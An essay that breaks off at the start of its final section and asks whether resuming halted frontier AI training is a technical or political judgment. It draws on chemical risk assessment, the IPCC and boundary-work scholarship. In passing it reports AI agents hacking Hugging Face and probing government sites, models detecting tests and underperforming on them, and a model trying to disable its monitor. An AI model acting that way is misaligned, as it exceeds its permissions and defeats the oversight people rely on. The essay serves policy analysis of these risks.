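# Is declaring frontier AI training safe to resume a technical or a political judgment?

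## The decision to resume and the questions inside it

Frontier AI training produces models that match or exceed the most capable ones that exist. In a training run, developers feed a model vast amounts of data, or set it tasks and reward successful attempts (reinforcement learning). Computers adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs better. Nobody fully knows beforehand what the finished model will be able to do, which is one reason people propose stopping such runs. A halt is a stop to some class of AI training or use, whether a company, a government or a treaty imposes it. The restart decision is the decision to lift a halt, wholly or in stages.

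According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), as of early December 2026 companies have halted and resumed training, and the heads of leading developers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, are calling for a slower pace, which Altman distinguishes from stopping. There is no international halt. Amodei considers the chances of a joint pause with China "very low", though he thinks "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

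A halt can be narrow or wide. It may stop every training run above some amount of computing power, only reinforcement learning, or only the largest run a company has planned. It may also cover the use of models inside a laboratory. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that in the summer of 2026, after the company's models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller ones, partly to see how the models behaved. Because some of the evidence about safety comes from training itself, a halt that also forbade the smaller runs would cut off some of the evidence people need to lift it.

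Every halt needs a rule for ending it. Without one, either the halt becomes a permanent ban that nobody voted for, or whoever has the power to resume does so when the disadvantages of waiting grow too large, for reasons nobody agreed on beforehand. The rule might be a date, but a date arrives whether or not anyone has learned anything. It might instead be a condition, as when OpenAI paused training again in September 2026 and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A condition ties the restart to something that matters, but somebody must still judge whether it has been met, and in this case the company that wanted to train made that judgment.

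A safety finding is an expert body's statement about the risk of resuming, as distinct from the decision to resume. Even inside one firm, the decision can go against the finding. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The two roles are less separate than they appear, since the advisory group itself consists of OpenAI leaders, but the group and the leadership can still disagree.

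### Two simple answers

One view is that technical experts should decide when to resume training, because whether developers will be able to control the next model is an engineering fact that no vote can change. These experts can test models, inspect their internals and find holes in the safeguards. Aircraft passengers similarly leave it to engineers to judge whether the wing will hold. On this view, politicians who overrule the experts only add the chance of a mistake. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in September, when it said training would resume once the safeguards were good enough.

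The other answer is that permitting someone to impose a risk on everyone is a political act. If a training run could end in catastrophe, the danger falls on billions of people who did not start it, may gain little from it and cannot opt out. Expertise in neural networks gives researchers no special right to decide how much danger other people should bear, and many of the best-informed researchers work for the companies that want to resume. On this view, experts may advise, but a body that answers to the public has to decide. Some proposals require both kinds of approval. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

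Neither answer fits what people say when they give it. OpenAI's promise does not specify how confident is "confident" enough, or which harms the "additional safeguards" should guard against. Somebody has to decide both, because a test result cannot. President Trump's response to the calls for a slowdown is political, but it also depends partly on a technical question. He told reporters that same week that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China and he meant to keep it so. That is a judgment about what the country should want, and no experiment could refute it. But Condon reports that Trump also believes fears of AI are overblown. That is a belief about likelihood, so experiments bear on it, and winning an election does not make it true.

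### The division of 1983

American regulators faced the same problem with chemicals decades earlier. During the 1970s, laboratories learned to detect smaller traces of more substances that might cause cancer, and each attempt to restrict one, such as saccharin or formaldehyde, led to a dispute over whether the science supported the restriction. Congress ordered a study, which the National Research Council published in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. Specialists call it the Red Book, and it became the standard source for the distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it.

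The committee defined risk assessment as the characterization of the potential harm to human health from exposure to environmental hazards. It has up to four steps. Assessors establish whether a substance can cause the harm, how the harm grows with the dose, and how much of the substance people take in, then combine these findings into an estimate of the risk and its uncertainties. Risk management is the choice among possible responses. It draws on the assessment, but also on costs, engineering and politics, and the committee wrote that it "necessarily requires the use of value judgments", for example on whether a risk is acceptable. For AI, risk assessment means estimating what harm could happen and how likely it is, and risk management means deciding how to respond.

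The committee wanted to keep the desire for a certain decision from influencing the risk estimate. Assessors have to fill gaps in the data with assumptions, and more than one assumption may be scientifically respectable. In the committee's example, an earlier study had used three mathematical models to calculate the dose of a carcinogenic nitrosamine that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Two models put it at 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, and the third put it at 2.7, ninety times the lowest figure. An official could choose whichever model supports the decision he already wants, whether to restrict the chemical or leave it alone, and call the result science. The committee warned that once outsiders suspect this, even wrongly, the assessment loses credibility and the decision can lose legitimacy. Much the same concern applies to resuming AI training, because a company eager to train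 has a motive to choose assumptions that lower the estimated risk, while an agency that fears blame for a disaster has a motive to choose ones that raise it.

The committee rejected proposals from industry groups and some members of Congress to largely separate the scientists from the officials. Its survey of four agencies found no clear evidence that separating the staffs reduced the influence of policy on the estimates. Isolation also has drawbacks, because assessors need to know which options are being considered, and officials need to hear directly from assessors how uncertain the estimates are. The committee instead asked agencies to distinguish science from policy conceptually. Before deciding, an agency should publish a written assessment that marks which conclusions rest on evidence and which on policy, and an independent panel of scientists should review it. The panel's criticism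 would not bind agencies, because the authority for their actions "must remain their own".

The committee also acknowledged that assessment involves values. It counted 25 points in the first step alone at which an assessor must make a judgment, and found that science often gives no definitive answer. It called the choices made there "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader economic and political choices of risk management. Reading the 1983 scheme as "experts estimate, politicians decide" leaves out these policy choices inside the estimate, which are the part of the scheme that matters most for a restart. AI probably involves more of them than toxicology, because there is no equivalent of animal testing for a future model.

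### Five questions

The decision to resume training involves at least five questions: which harms count, how likely they are, how much evidence is enough, how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit, and whose consent is needed. Dividing the decision into two jobs doesn't separate all of these questions.

A panel cannot begin until someone has told it which harms count. The usual candidates are cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. Mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few firms are slower and harder to measure, but many people would include them. A halt could also harm people if it delays a medicine. Experts can discover harms that nobody had thought of, but the decision to leave one out is not an empirical finding. The toxicologists of 1983 faced smaller versions of this problem, such as whether to count benign tumours along with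 malignant ones and which groups of people to protect first.

The most technical of the five questions is how likely the harms are, provided that the question is stated in full. A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period, a set of safeguards and an alternative for comparison. The alternative to resuming now is continuing the halt, which carries its own risks, for instance if developers outside it keep training.

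Even a good estimate leaves open how much evidence is enough. The evidence threshold is how improbable serious harm must be, given the evidence, before anyone calls training safe. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, at which a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, but it tightened its controls because it could not show otherwise, and it undertook to slow work on the model until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that waited for proof of danger would have continued despite having the same test results. The choice between these policies depends on whether one thinks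 it is worse to stop unnecessarily or to continue and cause harm. The 1983 committee placed such choices within risk assessment. Its list of judgments for assessors includes, for each of three kinds of data, what statistical significance to require before a result counts as positive.

Risk tolerance is the level of risk a decision-maker accepts in return for a benefit. It is easy to confuse with the evidence threshold because both may be expressed as a percentage. But a panel could refuse to call training safe at a given level of risk, and a government could accept all of the panel's reasoning and still resume because it thinks the benefits are worth the risk. People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about how much risk to accept, because they may value cures or economic growth differently, or give more or less weight to people not yet born. The National Research Council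 committee made management responsible for judging whether a risk is acceptable.

The committee barely had to ask whose consent a restart needs, because it started from the premise that the American public, through Congress, had given federal agencies the authority to restrict chemicals. Most of the people at risk had therefore already consented, at least in law. A company that halts its own training has no such mandate to resume, and its own promise doesn't require one. A government has a mandate from its citizens but not from the rest of the world, which a runaway model would also endanger. Other governments may not want to take part. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's call for a slower pace by accusing American companies of "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow down.

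### A hypothetical panel

Suppose a government has halted frontier training and asks a panel of scientists whether it is safe to resume. The panel reports that resuming now carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover, and that extending the halt by a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. Suppose also that the panel is honest and competent, and that nobody disputes the figures.

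The panel has estimated how likely one harm is, now and a year from now, but it has not said whether 1% is low enough to call training safe to resume. Either its instructions specified which harm to assess or the panel chose it. Some readers will find the figure reassuring. Others would refuse to board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing, and will be appalled that anyone proposes to expose the whole world to that risk. The two estimates also do not settle whether to wait. A year's delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point, and whether that justifies waiting depends on what would be lost during the year, who would bear the loss and how bad the catastrophe would be.

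If the panel had put "safe" or "not yet safe" at the top of its report, as the government would probably have preferred, it would have chosen a risk threshold on the public's behalf, perhaps without noticing. If the government had announced in advance that training may resume once the estimated chance of catastrophe falls below, say, 0.7%, the scientists could answer yes or no without choosing the threshold themselves. They would say no today, and yes in a year if their forecast holds. The government would still have to defend its choice of 0.7%.

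## What the IPCC means by policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive

Climate scientists have given governments conditional answers of this kind for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, assesses published research on climate change for its 195 member governments but does no research of its own. Its reports are supposed to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning that they inform choices about climate policy without recommending one. An IPCC author may write that a carbon tax of a given size would probably cut emissions by a given amount, or that it would cost poor households a larger share of their income, but not that a country ought to adopt the tax.

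The scientific bodies that now advise governments on AI have copied this rule almost word for word, but not the procedure that goes with it. That omission affects what they could tell a government about lifting a halt.

### Who writes and who approves

Under IPCC procedures (2013), governments decide whether to prepare a report and agree on its outline. They and accredited observer organisations nominate experts. An elected bureau picks the lead authors from the nominees and from other experts it knows through their publications, aiming for a range of scientific views and regions. The authors write the chapters mainly from published literature. They must set out any minority view that has significant scientific support. They express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments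 comment on the second.

Governments then treat the chapters and the summary differently. The chapters, which can run to thousands of pages, need only "acceptance", which means that delegates agree the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through it line by line. The lead authors remain responsible for it. The Summary for Policymakers, the short document that ministers and journalists are likely to read, needs "approval", which means that delegates discuss and agree on every line. A scientist who helped lead the IPCC's report on climate change and land described one of these approval sessions in ECO Magazine as gruelling. Delegates had five days to settle about 40 pages, plus a reserve day that they often need.

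Under the written rules, approval of the summary signifies that it is consistent with the chapters, and the coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to make sure of it, which falls short of a veto. In practice, the consistency requirement protects authors fairly well against additions. If a delegation at the approval session proposes a sentence that the chapters don't support, the authors can object in front of everyone, and it is hard for the delegation to insist. The requirement protects them less well against deletions, because a summary can omit a true finding without contradicting the chapters. A delegation can also bargain over a sentence until it is too vague for anyone to object to.

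The chapters generally keep material that is lost from the summary. Oddly, though, authors can still change the chapters after acceptance, beyond grammar and small edits, where necessary for consistency with the summary (IPCC, 2024). They must list these changes in writing.

Governments put up with line-by-line approval because a government that has agreed to every line of a summary can't easily dismiss the science at the next climate negotiation. But the wording suffers. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, succeeded in weakening the message of the summary of the IPCC's sixth synthesis report. The article draws on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only outlet allowed to watch delegates approve the summary.

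### What counts as dangerous

The closest match in climate policy to "safe to resume" is the phrase "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (anthropogenic means caused by people). In Article 2 of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent such interference. They gave no number, but they said the level should be reached soon enough to let ecosystems adapt naturally, keep food production from being threatened and allow economic development to continue sustainably. These conditions narrow the phrase a little, but they don't specify which ecosystems or whose food production must be protected.

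In April 1999 the IPCC approved nine questions, based on submissions by governments, for its next synthesis report. The first, as the IPCC (2001) printed it, was what scientific, technical and socio-economic analyses can contribute to determining what is dangerous. Whoever drafted that question assumed that someone other than the scientists would decide what is dangerous. Governments could have asked the IPCC to find the dangerous level, treating danger as if it were a property of the atmosphere that a scientist could measure, much as safety can be treated as if it were a measurable property of a training run.

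The IPCC said that the natural, technical and social sciences can supply essential evidence for deciding how much warming is dangerous, but that such decisions are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes", which take account of development, equity and sustainability as well as uncertainty and risk. It added that the basis for the judgment will vary among regions, because the consequences of warming and the capacity to adapt both vary. A low-lying island and a rich inland country can accept the same projections and reasonably disagree about how much warming is dangerous.

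The IPCC offered five "reasons for concern" instead of a threshold: risks to unique and threatened systems such as coral reefs, risks from extreme weather, the uneven distribution of impacts, the total impact worldwide, and the risk of large-scale, high-impact events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The IPCC kept them separate because no single measure, such as money, captures all the relevant risks.

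The companion volume on impacts turned the five reasons into a diagram that climate scientists call the "burning embers". Each reason has a vertical bar. Height along the bar shows the rise in global temperature, and the colour shifts from white through yellow to red as the risk grows. The bar for threatened systems turns red at a lower temperature than the bar for large-scale events, so somebody who cares most about coral reefs will want to stop warming earlier than somebody who worries mainly about ice sheets. Both can use the same diagram, which does not mark a temperature at which danger begins.

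The diagram also involves judgment, since experts chose the five headings and decided how much harm turns a bar from yellow to red. They prepared an update for the 2007 assessment, but the IPCC left it out after several governments objected. A group of the scientists published it in a journal in 2009, and the IPCC brought the diagram back in 2014. Governments eventually chose a temperature limit themselves, adopting the goal of holding warming below 2°C in the Cancún Agreements of 2010. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they tightened this to well below 2°C and agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C.

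### Advice that begins with "if"

At the same conference in Paris, governments invited the IPCC to report by 2018 on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and on the emission pathways that would limit warming to that level. Because governments had already set the goal, the IPCC could work out what followed from it without having to say whether 1.5°C was the right goal.

*Global Warming of 1.5°C*, published in October 2018, is best known for a conditional finding. If warming is to stay at 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, global carbon dioxide emissions must fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. For 2°C, the figures are about 25% by 2030 and net zero around 2070. The report also projects that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. Readers can accept all of these numbers whether they think the 1.5°C target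 is far too expensive or too lax.

Governments also wanted to know whether the goal was feasible. The authors assessed six dimensions of feasibility separately, from geophysics to institutions, and declined to give a yes or no answer. A physically possible pathway may still require laws that no parliament would pass, and scientists have no special way of knowing what a parliament will do.

Conditional advice is weak in practice because people drop the condition. Much of the press coverage in 2018 turned the 2030 figure into a claim that the world had twelve years left to prevent catastrophe. The scientists had written that a certain target implied a certain schedule, but many readers took the deadline itself to be a scientific finding.

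A conditional report on AI would need a government to state a target first. In climate policy this took 18 years, from the convention to the Cancún Agreements. No government has yet said which catastrophes from frontier training it would tolerate some risk of, or how much risk. Without a target, a scientific panel can choose one itself, which breaks the rule against prescribing policy, or it can show what each of several possible targets would require.

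### Where the norm strains

In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's volume on cutting emissions. The draft contained graphs that sorted countries by the World Bank's income groups and showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from upper-middle-income countries, above all China. The climate convention uses a 1992 list instead, which places heavier duties on countries then considered developed. Some developing countries objected that the new grouping would prejudge the negotiations for the Paris Agreement, so delegates removed the graphs from the summary but left them in the underlying report.

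The dispute was about how to group countries, not really about the numbers, and no grouping was neutral. Income groups draw attention to who emits more now, while the 1992 list draws attention to who was already rich and had emitted most by then. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who helped write the volume, argued in *Science* that year that the choice of how to present data has political implications, which scientists should recognise and discuss with governments. The same problem would soon arise in a report on resuming AI training, because a chart of risk by country would support different policies from a chart of risk by company, even if both used the same test results.

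Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the IPCC as an institution, found a subtler problem in the scenarios themselves. In *The IPCC and the politics of anticipation* (2017) and later work, they examined the 2014 assessment's routes to limiting warming to 2°C, which economists produce with computer models that find the cheapest way to meet a temperature target. Most of these scenarios relied on negative emissions, which means removing enormous amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. The main method was to grow plants, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide, which almost nobody was doing at the time.

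Those scenarios were all conditional, so no author had recommended anything. But if nearly all of them rely on the same unproven technology, policymakers start to treat it as a normal part of climate policy, and slow cuts now look compatible with an ambitious goal. This was partly due to the modellers' assumptions, such as the discount rate, which makes a cost in 2080 count for much less than the same cost today. Beck and Mahony concluded that the IPCC helps to shape the futures it describes and should take responsibility for that.

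This objection seems to me the most serious one for AI, so it needs a concrete case.

Suppose a panel described five ways to resume training, and all five assumed that AI systems would soon do most of the safety research. Even if each option were sound given that assumption, a government choosing among them would have accepted the assumption without debating it.

The 2018 report partly addressed the criticism. It highlighted four illustrative pathways, one of which used tree planting and much lower energy demand instead of burning plants and burying the carbon.

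A more general criticism is that claiming neutrality hides the choices authors still make. They choose what to model, which harms to count, and when the evidence is strong enough to state a finding. Philosophers discuss this last choice as the problem of inductive risk. Sociologists add that calling a question scientific is a way of claiming authority over it, which they call boundary work. On this view, the IPCC's rule leaves values in a report but makes them harder to see.

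Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch replied to these criticisms in *Cartography of pathways* (2015). Edenhofer is an economist who co-chaired the working group whose summary caused the trouble in Berlin, and Kowarsch is a philosopher. They concede that facts and values are entangled and that no procedure will fully separate them. They reject the idea that experts should identify the best policy. They also reject having politicians set the goals and experts find the means, because learning about the means can give people a reason to change the goal. If meeting a temperature target would require so much farmland for energy crops that food prices soared, a government might reconsider the target, the crops or both.

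They propose instead that experts act as mapmakers. Experts should explore several policy paths that start from different values, and state each path's goal, means, side effects and underlying value judgments. Politicians and the public then debate the paths, and the experts revise them as the debate or the evidence changes.

This is a better account of the norm than the slogan, because it tells authors what to do with values they can't avoid. It doesn't fully answer Beck and Mahony, since somebody still decides which paths to draw, and a path that no modeller finds interesting will be missing. It also wouldn't have saved the graphs in Berlin, because it depends on governments being willing to look at all the paths.

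### How AI bodies copied the norm

In August 2025 the UN created a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and lets the panel add thematic briefs when it sees fit. The panel's remit excludes military AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

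The resolution does not provide for an approval session. The panel's co-chairs hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but no delegate goes through the text. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, but the richer countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Speed also mattered, because an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI.

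So the UN panel can publish quickly and no government can delete its graphs, but no government has endorsed any of its text either. The United States has objected to the panel itself. Inquirer Plus reported that the US representative, Lovelace, refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of members lacked transparency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres answered that the 40 members had come from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. The panel is also not fully independent of industry, since Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms.

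The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), published in July, includes several findings that bear directly on a restart decision. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, will follow instructions, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Some developers restrict models that exceed a risk threshold, but they define the threshold themselves, without outside verification. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but the evidence may come too late.

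None of this is an instruction to governments to halt or resume anything. Elsewhere the panel came closer to prescription. It called a move from moderating content to regulating system design "the most urgent governance shift required", and wrote that "proactive investment is needed" to serve more of the world's languages. Delegates at an IPCC session would probably have disputed both phrases. Guterres was openly prescriptive, telling governments at the launch "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That is roughly the right division of roles, because an official rather than the scientists said what ought to happen.

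In September the panel issued its first thematic brief, on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. According to the panel's page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief offers practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options "rather than issuing recommendations". The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says it does not take this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. People therefore can't cite the missing estimate as reassurance when arguing to resume training, or the brief as a forecast of disaster when arguing to prolong a halt.

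Critics nevertheless considered both documents political. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the *Preliminary Report* defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train it, and that this attempt at neutrality is itself political. He acknowledged that the panel also blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, at least in its discussion of persuasion, but he thought the definition weakened that point.

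Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the brief's choice of case and its framing. The panel treated the break-in chiefly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals their developers did not intend. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue that the company neglected ordinary security and should face liability for it. The brief is less one-sided than they suggest, since it discusses civil liability and traces the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices. But their complaint matters for a halt, because a panel can influence the conditions for a restart by deciding what kind of failure it is investigating. If the training method caused the incident, training should wait until researchers have a better method, whereas if negligence caused it, training could resume once the company has fixed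 its security and accepted liability.

The other large assessment began earlier, when governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned a series of scientific reports. In the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 contributing experts reviewed the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers can manage them. An advisory panel included nominees of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, on its page *International AI safety report 2026*, notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The UN panel relied on the report for the evidence dilemma and for the warning that assurance of safety now depends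 largely on the goodwill of developers.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He also signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban. The norm permits this because it applies only to what a report recommends, so its authors can still campaign in their own names. Opponents of a halt may still doubt that he keeps his roles as chair and advocate separate, and without an approval session they have no chance to challenge the text line by line.

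### A report on resuming training

If governments asked for an IPCC-style report on lifting a halt, its authors could describe what happened in the smaller training runs that continued and how often monitors caught agents breaking rules. They could also state how confident they are that the results would carry over to a larger model, explain why experts disagree about loss of control, and assess the risks of prolonging the halt.

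They could draw a version of the burning embers with separate bars for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, unemployment and the concentration of power. The vertical axis would be difficult to choose because AI has no equivalent of global temperature, which everyone can measure and which drives most of the harms from climate change. Computing power is easy to measure, but a newer model can be more dangerous than an older one that used more of it. Test scores track ability better, but the UN panel warns that models may detect tests and underperform on them.

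Experts assessing whether to resume training could follow Edenhofer and Kowarsch and map several paths: resume at once, resume in stages with a review after each, wait for a specified advance in control methods, or keep the halt indefinitely. They would state each path's expected benefits and harms, and the values that would lead someone to prefer it. Resuming at once might appeal to people who give great weight to patients waiting for new medicines, and an indefinite halt to people who think no benefit justifies a risk of extinction.

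They could say whether it is safe to resume only if governments had already set a limit, such as the 0.7% in the earlier example.

Even then, the scientists might have no estimate to compare with the limit. In the passage that Tucker and his co-authors quote, the UN panel wrote that there is "no reliable estimate" of how likely outcomes such as human extinction are. The scientists might therefore have to answer the 0.7% question by saying that nobody can tell whether training meets the limit. The government would have to decide whether a halt continues in that case, and it would do better to decide before it commissions the report.

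The full IPCC procedure would also be slow. Even the special report on 1.5°C took almost three years from invitation to publication, whereas OpenAI halted training twice within a few months in 2026. The UN panel's brief appeared about two months after the events it examined, but it was an "advance unedited version" that no government had approved. If governments insisted on approving a restart report line by line, the American and Chinese delegations would both take part, and each would have reasons to object to any sentence about which country could safely resume first.

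## How the line between science and policy gets drawn

Under the IPCC's rule, scientists inform governments, which make the decisions. This works only if both can tell which questions are scientific, and the Berlin dispute over how to group countries shows that they sometimes can't. Sociologists who have studied such disputes find that people draw the line between science and policy during the argument, and that where they draw it affects who gets to decide.

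If governments halt AI training, whoever writes down which harms an expert panel should examine will draw part of the line between science and policy before the panel meets. Biologists took this step in 1974 and 1975, when they stopped some of their own experiments and then had to agree on how to resume them.

### Boundary work

Philosophers have long looked for a feature that all science has and nothing else does. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could refute it. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead studied how scientists tell the public what is special about science, a practice he called boundary work. He found that they pick characteristics that make science contrast well with a rival, and that the choice depends on what they want from the audience.

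One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who gave popular lectures in London and wanted more public money and university posts for scientists. The clergy stood in his way because they had authority over education and over how people explained nature. So did the engineers, who had built steam engines and telegraphs, as many Britons believed, without much help from scientists. Tyndall described science as useful and tied to observable facts when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical, concerned with the unseen causes behind the facts, and worth having even if nobody found a use for it when he argued against the engineers. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of bad faith, since science is both practical and theoretical and Tyndall could emphasise whichever side helped him against each opponent.

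Scientists also do boundary work to avoid blame and control. In August 1982 the US Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers planned for an optical engineering conference, because Soviet scientists would be there and some of the work might have military uses. A month later a panel of the National Academy of Sciences argued that universities do basic research, that very little of the technology reaching the Soviet military came from that research, and that the government should therefore not restrict it. The panel also argued that America's technological lead depends on basic research, and hinted that the research needed more money. Gieryn noticed that the panel separated basic from applied research less sharply when it wanted support than when it wanted freedom from controls.

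An AI company could do the same. Describing the restart decision as an engineering matter would keep it with the company's own engineers. After an accident, the company could say that the acceptable level of risk was always for society to decide. Each description is partly true, as Tyndall's were, so the way to judge them is to break the decision into smaller questions and ask who benefits from calling each one technical.

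### Regulators and their advisers

Jasanoff examined similar arguments in American regulation in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (1987) and developed the analysis in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about scientific advisers as an extra branch of government. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she summarises her conclusion that advisers and officials create the boundary between science and policy as they give and take advice, rather than working from one that already exists.

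The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provided many of her examples. In the 1970s it had to restrict chemicals before anyone could prove that they caused cancer in people, so it relied on evidence of tumours in laboratory animals. In 1972, to justify its action against the pesticide DDT, it set out seven "cancer principles" for interpreting such evidence. According to Jasanoff's (1992) *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, Velsicol, which made two other pesticides, asked the agency to submit the principles to the National Academy of Sciences for review. EPA stressed in reply that they were policy, which meant they needed no scientific review. Yet in the proceedings against the same two pesticides, it asked the judge to accept them as facts, so that it would not have to prove them in court.

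EPA's opponents also moved the line between science and policy. The White House budget office, which thought the agency exaggerated risks, asserted in 1991 that there was no accepted scientific basis for assuming that animal results can be meaningfully applied to humans. If so, a large part of EPA's risk assessment was policy, which a budget office has a better claim to challenge than science.

The National Research Council's 1983 advice to label the policy choices in an assessment still seems good, but Jasanoff's history suggests that openness invites more challenges. EPA kept spelling out its reasoning in response to lawsuits. The seven principles had become seventeen by 1975, and a White House science office listed thirty-one in 1985. Each time, critics found more assumptions to attack. In ordinary research, scientists gradually stop asking how a colleague reached a result because they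 are busy building on it. But a regulator's finding leads to a decision that costs somebody money, which gives them a reason to keep asking. A panel on AI training should expect the same scrutiny from whichever side dislikes its answer.

Some expert advice did end disputes, at least for a while. In 1981 EPA caused an uproar when it defended a lenient policy on formaldehyde by citing a "science court" made up mostly of industry experts and EPA staff. Later in the decade EPA took a stricter view, and the industry cited new experiments on rats to argue that low doses were less dangerous than EPA assumed. This time EPA consulted its Science Advisory Board, a group of outside scientists. The board wouldn't accept EPA's claim that the new data were unreliable without better support, so EPA convened a separate panel of experts. The panel called the experiments an important first step that needed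 further validation, and EPA kept its position. Jasanoff thinks the second process succeeded because it satisfied both scientists, who expect peer review, and the political demand for wide consultation.

She adds that such endings are likely only when the question is narrow, as it was for formaldehyde, a well-studied substance with a limited community of specialists. The wider dispute about how to interpret animal tests never ended. Whether a model tried to disable its monitor during testing is a similarly narrow question, but whether it is safe to resume frontier training is much closer to the dispute over animal tests.

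An independent body can also make a value judgment look scientific. In 1990 a committee of the Science Advisory Board published a report ranking environmental risks by seriousness. The committee wrote that values always will, and should, influence such a ranking, and its chairmen called the work more policy-oriented than usual. Many people still saw the report as science because independent scientists had produced it.

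In 2001, the political scientist David Guston defined a boundary organisation as one in which people from science and politics both take part, professionals mediate between them, and the organisation is separately accountable to each side. *Boundary Organizations*, by Lemos and Kirchhoff, explains that this should keep politicians from distorting the science and scientists from dominating the policy. An example is the Health Effects Institute, which EPA and the car industry set up in 1980 and funded jointly to study exhaust fumes. After problems emerged in a consultant's research on carbon monoxide, EPA asked the institute for a new study. According to Jasanoff, the results, published in 1989, caused no political controversy, even though they mattered for regulation.

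AI developers and a regulator could fund a testing institute on the same terms. It would work best on questions both sides had already agreed to ask, as the car makers and EPA had with carbon monoxide.

Individual scientists face a similar choice of role. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes an issue advocate, who uses expertise to argue for one course of action, from an honest broker, who sets out the range of options and leaves the choice to others. Pielke considers open advocacy legitimate but objects to scientists who push a policy while claiming only to report the facts. He also explains that facts can settle a decision when people share a goal. If a tornado is approaching a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so a good forecast is nearly enough for them to decide what to do. Better data won't settle an argument about abortion,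 because people disagree about values.

Deciding whether to resume AI training is partly like deciding what to do in Pielke's tornado example, because almost nobody wants to lose control of AI. But the people in Pielke's building give up very little by going down to the basement. A long halt could mean giving up much more, and people differ about how much they would sacrifice to reduce the risk.

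### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the combination, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into these bacteria. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people.

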